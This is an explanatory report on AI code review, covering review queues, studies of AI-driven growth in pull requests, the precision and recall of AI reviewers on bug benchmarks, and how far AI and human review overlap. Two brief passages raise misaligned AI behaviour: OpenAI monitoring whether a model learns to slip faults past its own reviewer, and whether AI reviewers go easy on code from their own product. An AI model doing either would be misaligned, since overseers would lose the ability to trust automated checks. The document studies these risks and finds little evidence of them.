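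The formula assumes that changes arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that most reviews are short and a few are very long (an exponential distribution), that the team works like a single reviewer who takes one change at a time, and that nobody withdraws a change or hurries because the line is long. Real teams break all of these assumptions, so the table can't reliably predict an actual team's delay. But delay still rises steeply near full capacity whenever arrivals or review times vary.

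A team in this position can add reviewers, open fewer changes, spend less time reviewing each one, or let an AI reviewer approve some of them. If 12 changes arrive each day and AI approves half, people have six left to review and the mean delay falls to a quarter of a day. The delay would probably fall by less in practice, because AI would approve the easy changes and leave people the ones that take longer to review.

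### What happens after review

A reviewed change still has to pass through other stages before anyone can use it. Suppose agents open 15 changes a day, reviewers can handle 10, and the people who test each release can handle 12. Only 10 changes a day are released. If the team abolishes review, that number rises to 12, and the remaining changes wait for testing instead. That is a 20 percent gain, and the number won't rise further until the team speeds up testing.

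Economists call this the weak-link problem. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) models software production as a series of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with more human effort. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human effort. The paper estimates an elasticity of 0.25, which is low.

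As an example of this limit, let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that follows, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, chosen only for illustration, output is ((X⁻³ + H⁻³)/2)^(−1/3). Doubling the code without adding human effort raises output by 21 percent, and even an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent.

Demirer and colleagues based the estimate on the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026, combined with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

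Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 2.8 times as many commits, the small saved changes that make up a pull request. They opened 2.5 times as many pull requests but published only 1.3 times as many releases.

Review, merging, testing and deciding when to publish all happen between a pull request and a release. The study doesn't separate them, so we can't tell from it how much of the loss is due to reviewers. Counting releases may also exaggerate the loss, since one release can contain more changes than the last. The sharpest drop comes before review starts. Developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code but made only 2.8 times as many commits.

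### How one company doubled its pull requests

One company nearly doubled its output of merged code without hiring many more reviewers, mostly by giving each change less human attention. This suggests that human review capacity isn't a fixed limit on how much code a company can merge.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the results using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

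AI probably doesn't account for all of that. The researchers also compared how each developer's output changed after adopting AI with how output changed over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at April 2026 levels of use. The developers chose when to start using AI, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools, and the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

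The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. The share on which human reviewers wrote comments fell from about 39 to about 21 percent, while the share they approved without comment stayed near half.

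These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a commented human review grew about 1.7 times, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout. Detailed review therefore behaved much like the fixed capacity in the queue example, and the company handled the remaining changes with silent approvals, AI reviews or both. Some people who approved silently may still have read the code.

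The company merged 91 percent of its pull requests before the change and 85 percent afterwards, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that reverts don't capture every defect or outage, or code that has become harder to maintain.

Review wasn't the only limit on the company's output. In codebases created since 2022, developers who adopted AI opened about 44 percent more pull requests. In older codebases, the increase was about 12 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference, but faster review wouldn't have removed it.

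Other organisations also seem to review less as they automate more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations with AI projects, and counts a change as reviewed only if someone other than its author formally reviewed it. Among "fleet operators" (presumably developers who run many agents at once), the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. It fell only to about 40 percent in projects that stayed active throughout, so part of the decline came from a changing mix of projects.

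### How much longer review takes

At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than the same developer's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size. They got about 9 percent more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. Developers may have given AI different kinds of tasks, so AI authorship may not be the cause of the delay.

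A 20 percent delay is modest for a review queue receiving three times as many changes. The company limited the delay by letting changes bypass the queue, and late in the period it began approving some of them automatically. The delay would probably have been much longer if every change had still needed careful human review.

*The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), by Faros, the vendor whose count of unreviewed merges appeared earlier, reports far larger delays. It compares the two quarters when each team used AI least with the two when it used AI most. Merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2 percent. The median wait for a first review rose by 156.6 percent, and the median time in review rose by 441.5 percent, to more than five times as long. The average pull request also grew by 51.3 percent.

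It is hard to judge how much these increases matter without the actual times. A rise in median review time from one hour to five and a half hours would matter much less than a rise from one day to five and a half days. There was also no comparison group, so anything else that changed at these companies while AI use was growing, such as a round of layoffs, could have contributed.

Faros blames review for the modest rise in merges, compared with a 98 percent rise in its 2025 report. But the two reports used different samples, and Faros warns against precise comparisons between them. Its data also show delays outside review. The average time a task spent in progress, before it reached review, rose by 225.2 percent, and the average time in testing rose by 33.7 percent. In the roughly one tenth of the data that covered releases, the time from writing code to running it in production rose by 480.4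 percent, while the number of releases per week fell by about 11 percent. Those teams would still have had a slow release process if every review had been instant.

Faros concludes that adding reviewers treats a symptom, and that agents should produce better code before anyone has to review it. Horthy reached a similar conclusion from his own experience. Both sell to companies with this problem.

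Some of the apparent bottleneck may be reviewers rejecting code that isn't good enough. In *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*, a podcast for LinearB, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, Lines reports that AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of human-written ones. But He and colleagues studied a company where AI-assisted pull requests merged at about the same rate as others. If LinearB's customers are rejecting poor code, faster approval would mainly help that code get in.

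### What faster writing costs open-source maintainers

A company that gives its own reviewers too many changes pays for the time they spend on them. In open source, the contributor of a change and the maintainer who reviews it are often strangers, and many maintainers are volunteers. An agent can save the contributor hours of work while adding to the maintainer's.

In October 2026, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects, published a survey of contributors and maintainers, *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026). In large projects (more than 50 contributors), 64 percent of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made review take longer. Respondents across all projects estimated that 25 percent of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI output, and the estimate for large projects was 31 percent. Burnout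 had replaced code quality as the main concern of maintainers of large projects.

The survey had 234 respondents, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026), so the figures for large projects come from a fairly small group. The figures are also estimates from memory, and maintainers may remember the bad submissions best. They also can't always tell whether AI wrote a submission.

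In the same survey, people who use AI said that it cuts their review time by more than 40 percent, yet maintainers of large projects said that review now takes longer. Both can be true if submissions grow faster than review capacity. In the queue example, cutting the time per review by 40 percent raises capacity from 10 changes a day to about 16.7. If submissions double at the same time, from 8 a day to 16, the mean delay rises from half a day to a day and a half.

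AI has sped up writing code more than some of the work of judging it. Contributors estimated that AI saved them 58 percent of their coding time. Maintainers saved the most time, about a quarter, in technical discussions and in evaluating proposals. On highly complex tasks, 21 percent of developers said AI made the work slower, because they had to track down subtle errors or mistaken assumptions.

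Sixty-one percent of contributors said they reviewed AI-assisted code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it, and only 5 percent reported little or no review. That is hard to reconcile with maintainers' estimate that a quarter of submissions are junk, unless a few careless contributors submit a large share of the code or careless contributors tend not to answer surveys. Of the projects' policies on AI contributions, 76 percent make contributors responsible for reviewing and testing their own changes before submitting them, which moves some of the reading back to the person who saved time by using an agent.

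The burden can also shrink. In 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, said the project was overwhelmed by worthless AI-written reports of security flaws. By April 2026, according to Help Net Security, he said these had stopped and the project was getting more and more good reports, almost all made with AI's help. These were bug reports rather than pull requests, but they suggest that some of the pressure on maintainers comes from the poor quality of submissions, not just their number.

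### Is the extra code worth having?

A team that produces more code may not deliver it sooner, and even if it does, users may not want what it delivers. There is strong evidence that the volume of code has increased. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports one of the largest increases, with the company's typical engineer merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026.

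Anthropic's eightfold figure counts lines of code, and the company warns that it is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March 2026 it polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower than that too. It says human review will become a bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude, so its figures don't show that review is already slowing the company down. But unless its engineers now spend far more time reviewing, each line must get less human attention than it did in 2024.

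In He and colleagues' study, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes per developer rose faster than the total, so the engineers didn't reach their target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The researchers caution that none of this measures what the added code accomplishes. Monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

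Faros' teams completed 66.2 percent more epics (large pieces of work, such as a major feature) per developer. This is some of the better evidence that AI helps teams finish things. But they also deleted 9.6 times as many lines of code per line added as they had before. They may have been clearing out old code or replacing AI-written code that had turned out badly, and we can't tell which from the data. Incidents per merged pull request also more than tripled.

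Demirer and colleagues looked directly for benefits to users by tracking new applications in Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, an older software download site. The number of new applications has generally grown since mid-2025, though it has changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen on any of the four, and a larger share of them fail to reach even a modest audience. The new applications may be worse, or people may need more time to find them. Faster code review would solve neither problem. The data exclude software that companies build for their own staff or sell to other businesses, where the benefits could be greater.

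Cutting human review should therefore help most where changes that users want are waiting for a reviewer and testing and release have spare capacity. A team can't tell from a long review queue alone whether it is in that position. Merge times at a company like Vercel can show how much waiting AI approval removes, but not whether customers got better software.

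## How does an AI reviewer work, and how often is it right?

A team that lets AI approve changes needs to know how many faults the AI reviewer will miss. Engineers at Anthropic mark fewer than 1 percent of their AI reviewer's findings as wrong, but that figure doesn't count the faults it missed. In a 2026 benchmark of known bugs, the best AI reviewer identified about 72 percent of them in its first five comments. Other tests have produced much lower figures.

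### From diff to comment

Most early AI reviewers saw only the diff and perhaps a few lines around it. Newer ones are agents, which can also open other files and run programs. Suppose an agent reviews the bookshop's change to stop customers from using a discount code twice.

The agent starts by reading the diff and the description. The diff changes the function that applies discounts so that it needs a list of the codes already used in the order. The agent then searches the repository for other code that calls this function and finds a page that handles orders paid partly by gift card. That page isn't in the diff and doesn't supply the list. The agent has now identified two possible bugs: gift-card orders may crash, and a code typed in capitals may get past the new rule.

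The agent checks both suspicions by running the program. A test order with a gift card crashes, so the agent keeps that finding, but it drops the other because the rule handles capitals correctly. It ranks the crash above a confusing variable name it also noticed, and comments on the relevant lines. The crash is the fault that reached the bookshop's customers after a colleague had approved the change.

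Anthropic's documentation for Code Review, its paid reviewer, describes a similar procedure that splits the work among several agents. Each agent looks for a different kind of fault, and a further step checks the possible faults against how the code behaves. The system then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them. By default it looks for bugs that would break the running product and ignores formatting and missing tests. It doesn't block a merge unless the customer builds a check that reads its results.

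OpenAI said in 2025 that GPT-5-Codex, a model it had trained for programming and code review, runs code and tests while reviewing. But when Yang, He and colleagues (2026) recorded the actions of AI reviewers built on ten different models in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the reviewers spent 75 percent of their turns reading and searching and only 8 percent running code.

An AI reviewer sometimes finds faults by running the program. While reviewing a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the program on them, and found that the code worked on only two of the nine livestream pages it tested. More often, an AI reviewer that has "confirmed" a fault has read more code and found an argument that the fault exists, without making the program fail.

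### Precision and recall

Suppose a week's pull requests contain 20 real faults. The team can set its AI reviewer to comment only on code that is probably faulty, or on any code that might be.

| | Cautious setting | Thorough setting |
|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | 15 | 50 |
| Real faults reported | 12 | 16 |
| False alarms | 3 | 34 |
| Precision (real faults ÷ comments) | 80% | 32% |
| Recall (real faults reported ÷ 20) | 60% | 80% |

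Precision is the share of reported problems that are real. The thorough setting has higher recall because it catches four more faults, but someone has to read 35 more comments, and 31 of those are false alarms.

Tools on the market differ in the same way. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared several of them on a benchmark that lists the known problems in each change. With two of the models tested, Anthropic's Claude Code found 23 to 29 percent of the listed problems, at a precision of 7 to 8 percent. OpenAI's Codex found only 5 percent, at a precision of 28 percent. The paper presents a rival tool, which scored higher overall. The paper's precision figures are probably too low for every tool, because a comment about a real problem missing from the list counts as a false alarm.

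### Why OpenAI gave up some recall

OpenAI chose the cautious end of this range. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that engineers stop using a reviewer that is slow or noisy, and then it protects nobody. The OpenAI team therefore accepted slightly lower recall in return for comments that engineers would trust. It wanted findings with the highest value of

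P(correct) × saving − checking cost − P(incorrect) × false-alarm cost

where P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right. Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes, a false alarm does another 15 minutes' worth of damage, and catching a certain bug now saves an hour later. The comment is worth posting if it is more than one-third likely to be right. If the bug would cost ten hours, a 5 percent chance is enough. A comment about a typo that saves two minutes isn't worth posting even if it is certainly right.

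The best setting therefore depends on what happens after the reviewer comments. If an author agent checks the findings, false alarms take up little human time. If no person will read the change, each true finding matters more, because nobody else is likely to catch the fault. Both favour a more thorough reviewer than OpenAI's. OpenAI makes the same adjustment when it trains models to write code, where its automated checks try to catch as many mistakes as possible and it tolerates more false alarms. The settings of a reviewer tuned for busy engineers may be wrong for a team that wants AI to approve changes alone.

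OpenAI also found that its GPT-5 model, when given only the diff, found many important problems but raised many false alarms. The model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole repository and could run code. Training it specifically for review improved the results again.

Extra context had the opposite effect in *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), where eight models reviewed 350 pull requests. When they saw only the diff, the models found between 15 and 31 percent of the problems that human reviewers had raised, and every model did worse as Kumar supplied more of the surrounding code. The results probably differ because Kumar fixed the extra material in advance, whereas OpenAI's reviewer could choose which files to open and run the code to test its ideas.

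In everyday use, OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Forty-six percent of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53 percent of the comments on human-written pull requests. These percentages don't measure the share of comments that were correct, because an author may ignore a correct comment about a minor problem or make a harmless change to satisfy a wrong one. The lower rate for Codex's code could mean that more of the comments were wrong, or that people who delegate work to an agent take less interest in the details.

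Reviewing a change can take much less computing than writing it, since a reviewer only has to find one thing wrong. To measure this, the OpenAI team collected problems in the company's own code that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The team then counted how many of these problems a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, found with different amounts of computing. Even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the change, the newer reviewer found a large share of the serious problems.

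But as the budget shrank, recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. A company that saves money with quick AI reviews therefore loses the most recall on the changes its agents wrote, whose review it most wants to automate. OpenAI suggests that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify. The test included no problems that the earlier AI reviewer had missed, so it couldn't measure recall on those.

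The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so OpenAI also watches for signs that the model is learning to get faults past its own checks. It can't measure this directly, so it compares how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in Codex's code and in human-written code. It reports that the reviewer has remained similarly effective on both.

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", because a team may start to treat a review with no findings as a guarantee that the change is safe. They add that merged changes at OpenAI now need follow-up bug fixes less often, but give no figure.

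### What Anthropic's figures measure

After Anthropic began using Code Review on its own code, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 percent to 54 percent. In one case, the system flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said later that they wouldn't have caught it alone. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

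The rise to 54 percent would mean little if the comments were wrong, but Anthropic reports that engineers marked under 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. The true error rate could be higher, because an engineer who thinks a comment is wrong may ignore it, and Anthropic doesn't say how many findings anyone rated. The figure also doesn't show that Anthropic's reviewer is far more accurate than OpenAI's, because Anthropic counted the findings that people rejected, while OpenAI counted the ones people acted on. A comment that the author ignores therefore counts as a success by Anthropic's measure and a failure by OpenAI's.

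Code Review found something in 84 percent of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31 percent of those with fewer than 50, with averages of 7.5 and 0.5 findings. Per line, however, the large changes received fewer findings, with fewer than 7.5 per thousand lines compared with more than 10 for the small ones. Large changes may contain more repetitive code with little to get wrong, or the reviewer may miss more in them.

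InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* quotes the AI researcher Nir Zabari, who complained that the announcement doesn't explain what each agent looks for or why the tool is better than others. The documentation now describes the process in more detail, but doesn't compare the tool with competitors or give its recall.

In June 2026, Anthropic described a retrospective test that came closer to measuring recall. Anthropic looked at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, and estimated that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users.

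This is more useful than counting accepted comments, because incidents reveal harmful bugs even if no reviewer noticed them. These bugs had also passed all the checks Anthropic used at the time, so catching a third of them would be a real gain on top of its existing review, though about two-thirds would still have reached users. The estimate doesn't cover the bugs that Anthropic's engineers had caught in review, so it can't show what would happen if the company removed engineers from the process. Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents it examined, how it decided that a comment counted as a catch, or how many other comments the engineers would have had to read.

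### What accepted comments leave out

Records of accepted comments can't measure recall, because nobody can accept or reject a comment the reviewer never made. Suppose the week's pull requests in the earlier example had contained 50 real faults instead of 20, and the cautious reviewer had missed all 30 extra faults. It would have posted the same 15 comments, and the engineers would have accepted the same 12. Its precision would still be 80 percent, but its recall would be 24 percent instead of 60.

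*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI reviewers on 174 pull requests to public Python projects. Each pull request had introduced a bug that someone later fixed. AI judges rated 78.0 percent of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's AI reviewer, as useful, but those comments identified only 8.1 percent of the known bugs. A team that looked only at the comments would have thought well of Gemini without knowing how many bugs it had missed.

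The best reviewers in that test found about a third of the bugs. They used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since overtaken, so the figure is a poor guide to what the best reviewers can do now. But a reviewer that uses a stronger model still needs to be tested on bugs the team already knows about.

### Tests on known bugs

Yang, He and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft built such a test, CRBugBench, from the histories of 98 popular open-source projects. It has 1,000 pull requests, each with a bug that people confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had spotted half of these bugs before the merge, and the rest were escaped defects, which the researchers traced back from later fixes. Each AI reviewer received the repository as it stood at the time, without being told that there was a bug, and ranked its findings by severity. Three AI judges decided by majority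 vote whether any finding matched the known bug.

In its first five findings, the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9 percent of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, identified 47.7 percent. Each Opus 5 review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Opus 5 found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed. The lower figure is arguably more relevant to users, who only encounter the bugs that reviewers miss. Opus 5's top finding alone identified only 36.2 percent of the missed bugs.

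A larger computing budget also helped here. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, found about 36 percent of the bugs at its lowest effort setting and 57 percent at its highest, which cost 23 times as much.

Performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent on private code, when the researchers ran four of the strongest models on 800 more pull requests from two very large codebases at one company. In the public projects, 46.1 percent of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 22.8 percent in the company's code. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. The models were also less likely to find a bug in larger changes. A company that relies on figures from public projects may therefore expect too much from AI review of its own code.

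In runs with the six strongest models, the AI reviewers opened the faulty file 95.6 percent of the time and commented on it 80.2 percent of the time, but correctly identified the bug only 56.2 percent of the time. Sometimes they accepted the author's explanation of the code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a condition didn't do what the description and a code comment said it should, but every model endorsed it. This is a particular concern when an AI agent wrote the code, because it usually writes the description too and can make the same mistake in both.

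CRBugBench measures recall but not precision. Opus 5 posted about six findings per review, most of them unrelated to the known bug, and the researchers didn't check whether they were real. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many such findings are real. The study had ten models search entire repositories for bugs and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Fewer than 9 percent of any model's findings matched one of those bugs, but a panel of AI judges judged 84 percent of a sample of the unmatched findings to be real.

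Paina and colleagues also estimate that, at their current pace, maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of the valid bugs unfixed for at least a decade. So even if nearly all of an AI reviewer's reports are correct, much of its work may go toward finding bugs that maintainers won't fix for years.

For security flaws, the best results are similar to Opus 5's in CRBugBench, but they come from newer models. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities into nine widely used programs, including Firefox. A finding counted only if it explained the cause of the flaw. Grok 4.6 found 78.1 percent, GPT-6 Sol 76.2 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 74.0 percent, differences small enough to be due to chance. The weakest model found 32.5 percent. In 68 percent of the misses,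 the model had commented on a file that contained the flaw but pointed to something else.

Adding more AI reviewers helped, but all eight models together still missed 23 of the 265 flaws. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number missed would be below one. A team that has one company's model check another's work gets some protection, but the two models are likely to miss some of the same flaws.

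Special security tools also had opposite effects on recall. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's equivalent raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the changes it finished reviewing, but cost about ten times as much and produced more findings to read. None of these tests measured how many findings were false alarms.

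The recall figures from CRBugBench and the security benchmark count only changes that contained a known fault, so raising several suspicions about each change did not lower a reviewer's score. An AI that approves changes has to tell the faulty ones from the sound ones. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested this at Amazon by asking models to accept or reject finished work without telling them who had written it. The models were right 53 percent of the time, little better than chance. The mistakes in this test were probably harder to spot than average, since the agents that wrote the code tended to submit it only after it had passed their own tests.

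## Do AI reviewers catch what human reviewers would have caught?

The best AI reviewers now catch most of the bugs that human reviewers catch, and many that people miss. These AI reviewers still miss some bugs that a person would have caught, and no published experiment seems to have measured how many of those get through when a team removes human review.

### A hundred defects

Suppose a month's changes contain 100 defects, of which a person would catch 40 and an AI reviewer 50. The AI catches more, but what the team would lose if the person stopped reviewing depends on how many of the person's 40 the AI misses.

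If the AI and the person catch defects independently, the person has a 40 percent chance of catching any defect, whether or not the AI caught it. The person then catches 20 of the AI's 50 misses, leaving 30 that both miss. If the AI catches everything the person does, both miss 50, the same as the AI alone. If they never catch the same defect, both miss only 10.

| Overlap between the person and the AI | Defects the AI misses alone | Defects both miss | Extra defects that escape without the person | Chance that the person catches a defect the AI missed |
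|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI catches everything the person does | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Independent catches | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| No defect in common | 50 | 10 | 40 | 80% |

Whether a team should keep its human reviewers depends on the last column, which can't be calculated from the AI's average score. Suppose an older AI catches 50 of 100 defects, including every one the human reviewers would catch, while a newer AI catches 70 but misses 30 that the human reviewers would catch. A team without human reviewers should prefer the newer AI because it misses fewer defects. But a team that has human reviewers would let 30 more defects through by removing them if it used the newer AI, and no more if it used the older one.

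The table also gives all defects equal weight. A human reviewer who catches only two defects that the AI misses may be worth keeping if one of those defects would have exposed customers' card details.

The person's 40 catches depend on how closely they read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that human reviewers have been writing fewer comments per thousand lines in the public AI research code it covers, which suggests that they are paying less attention. If hurried reviewers now catch 10 defects instead of 40, removing them can let at most 10 more through. A team in that position has a weaker case for keeping its current review process, though it could also give reviewers more time.

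### What Anthropic's incidents leave open

Anthropic estimated that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, but its existing checks had missed all of those bugs. In the example, the person misses 60 defects, and an AI that catches a third of those adds 20. We still don't know whether the AI would also catch the 40 defects that the person catches. Anthropic's estimate would be the same whether the AI caught all 40, so that removing the person let no more defects escape, or none of them, so that 40 more escaped.

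The estimate therefore supports adding AI review, but it doesn't show whether AI can replace human reviewers. Nor does OpenAI's recall test, which used only problems that an AI had already found.

### Testing AI on what people caught

CRBugBench comes closer to measuring this because human reviewers had caught half of its 1,000 bugs before the code was merged. Claude Opus 5 missed about 102 of those 500 bugs, but found 321 of the 500 that human reviewers had missed.

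Human reviewers had caught 36 percent of the 281 bugs that Opus 5 missed. That share depends on the even split, which the researchers chose. If human reviewers catch only a fifth of all bugs, the same detection rates imply they would catch about 12 percent of the ones Opus 5 misses. At those rates, Opus 5 would find more bugs than human reviewers unless they catch more than about three-quarters of all bugs, which seems unlikely given how people performed in earlier studies.

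This is some of the strongest evidence for AI review, although a busy author might dismiss a correct finding, and the models did worse on private code. A team that kept both human and AI reviewers would have caught another 102 bugs.

Other benchmarks find much less overlap. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) checks whether AI reviewers raise the same issues that people raised in real pull requests. A coding agent revises each change according to the AI's comments, and the researchers then test whether the revision fixed the issue. The review tools identified about 40 percent of the issues. The models that Kumar tested averaged about 26 percent when they saw only the diff.

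Both results date from March 2026, months before Anthropic released Opus 5, so newer models may account for some of the gap. The tests also count different things. CRBugBench contains only bugs that people confirmed and fixed, while reviewers of ordinary pull requests raise all sorts of issues, some of which an AI can overlook without missing a bug.

The overlap falls to almost zero for instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) compared three AI reviewers against 1,962 hand-checked concerns from human reviews of these files. The AI reviewers, which used GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the full repositories but raised only 1.3 to 3.9 percent of those concerns.

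Instruction files for AI agents are written in ordinary prose, so no compiler or test can show that a rule is wrong. One file had a rule telling agents to build a program with a version of the Go programming language that didn't exist when someone wrote the rule. Human reviewers often pointed out factual errors and missing information, while AI reviewers focused more on the structure of the text. The AI reviewers had no web access during the test, which must have made some facts harder to check, and vendors mainly design these tools to find bugs in code. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often AI reviewers miss bugs that cause crashes, but it suggests that they can be poor at noticing outdated or unnecessary instructions.

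### What people and AI comment on

In ordinary code review, too, people raise a wider range of concerns than AI reviewers do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations attached to specific lines of code in 300 public projects. A language model sorted the opening comments into the categories that Bacchelli and Bird had used at Microsoft.

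Over 95 percent of the AI reviewers' comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. About half of the human reviewers' comments suggested improvements. Human reviewers also discussed testing, shared knowledge about the project and asked questions to understand the change. These questions made up 31 percent of their comments on human-written code and 17 percent on agent-written code.

One human reviewer asked, "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" A question like this can reveal a defect without naming one, because the author may realise while answering that the removal was a mistake. Comparing how many defects human and AI reviewers report would leave out the human reviewer's part in finding it.

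Projects adopted 56.5 percent of the code changes that people suggested, but only 16.6 percent of those that AI reviewers suggested. However, the AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so each group contributed roughly 14,500 adopted suggestions. A developer may also find it harder to ignore a colleague than a bot, even when the suggestions are equally good.

The projects had reasons other than error for not adopting an AI suggestion. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted suggestions that someone had replied to. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7 percent of cases. In another 24 percent, the developer made a different fix, which suggests that the AI had often found a real problem. Most of the remaining suggestions were unnecessary, put off until later, a matter of preference, or about problems the developer claimed to have fixed already.

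These conversations can't show how many defects both people and AI would have caught. If an AI reviewer points out a fault first, a person who notices it has no reason to repeat the comment, so only the AI's comment is recorded. The data also don't identify the versions of the AI reviewers, and they end in November 2025, so the tools they cover are now at least a year old. Some people may have used AI to write comments under their own names.

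### What merge rates can show

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, presented at the 2026 Mining Software Repositories conference, concludes that AI reviewers can't effectively replace people. Its main evidence is the gap in merge rates, described earlier, between agent-written pull requests reviewed only by AI and those reviewed only by humans. The comparison covers 281 AI-reviewed and 1,176 human-reviewed pull requests, all from the 2025 AIDev dataset, so it doesn't include newer models.

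Projects closed 35 percent of the AI-reviewed changes without merging them, compared with 22 percent of the human-reviewed ones. The share left open was also twice as large for AI-reviewed changes. But the AI-reviewed group may include more changes that nobody wanted, and the groups may also differ in the size and purpose of their changes. A low merge rate isn't necessarily bad, since a good reviewer helps a project reject bad code.

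To test whether noisy comments explain the gap, the researchers examined the 98 AI-reviewed changes that projects had closed without merging. In 59 of them, fewer than a third of the comments seemed important. The researchers judged importance mainly by looking for words associated with problems such as crashes or security flaws, and this method can miss a useful comment about a logic error. They also didn't measure noise in the merged changes, so we can't tell whether those had less. Many of the comments came from security scanners rather than general AI reviewers.

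In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) studied changes that AI both wrote and reviewed. They identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests in public GitHub records from January 2024 to April 2026. An AI product they could identify had reviewed 248,641 of these (8.8 percent). The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them, a different product reviewed 45,269, and some had both kinds of review.

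Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that three of the four AI products they compared left more comments on their own pull requests than on those from other products. Copilot, for example, averaged 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on the others. Codex averaged about 0.9 in both cases. Someone worried about AI products going easy on their own code might have expected fewer comments when the author and reviewer were the same.

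This is weak evidence against favouritism because a few pull requests with many comments accounted for most of the difference. Copilot's own pull requests may also have been larger, or in different languages and projects, and more comments can mean more false alarms. The researchers didn't know which models the products used, whether people had also reviewed the changes, or which comments were correct. They say they can't tell from their data whether an AI author and an AI reviewer tend to miss the same faults.

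### Shared blind spots

If the agent writing the code misunderstands a requirement, a reviewer that uses the same model may misunderstand it the same way. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family share training data, design and the rewards that shaped their behaviour, so a team can't treat their mistakes as independent. This argument is about reviewers that judge the code without a separate specification.

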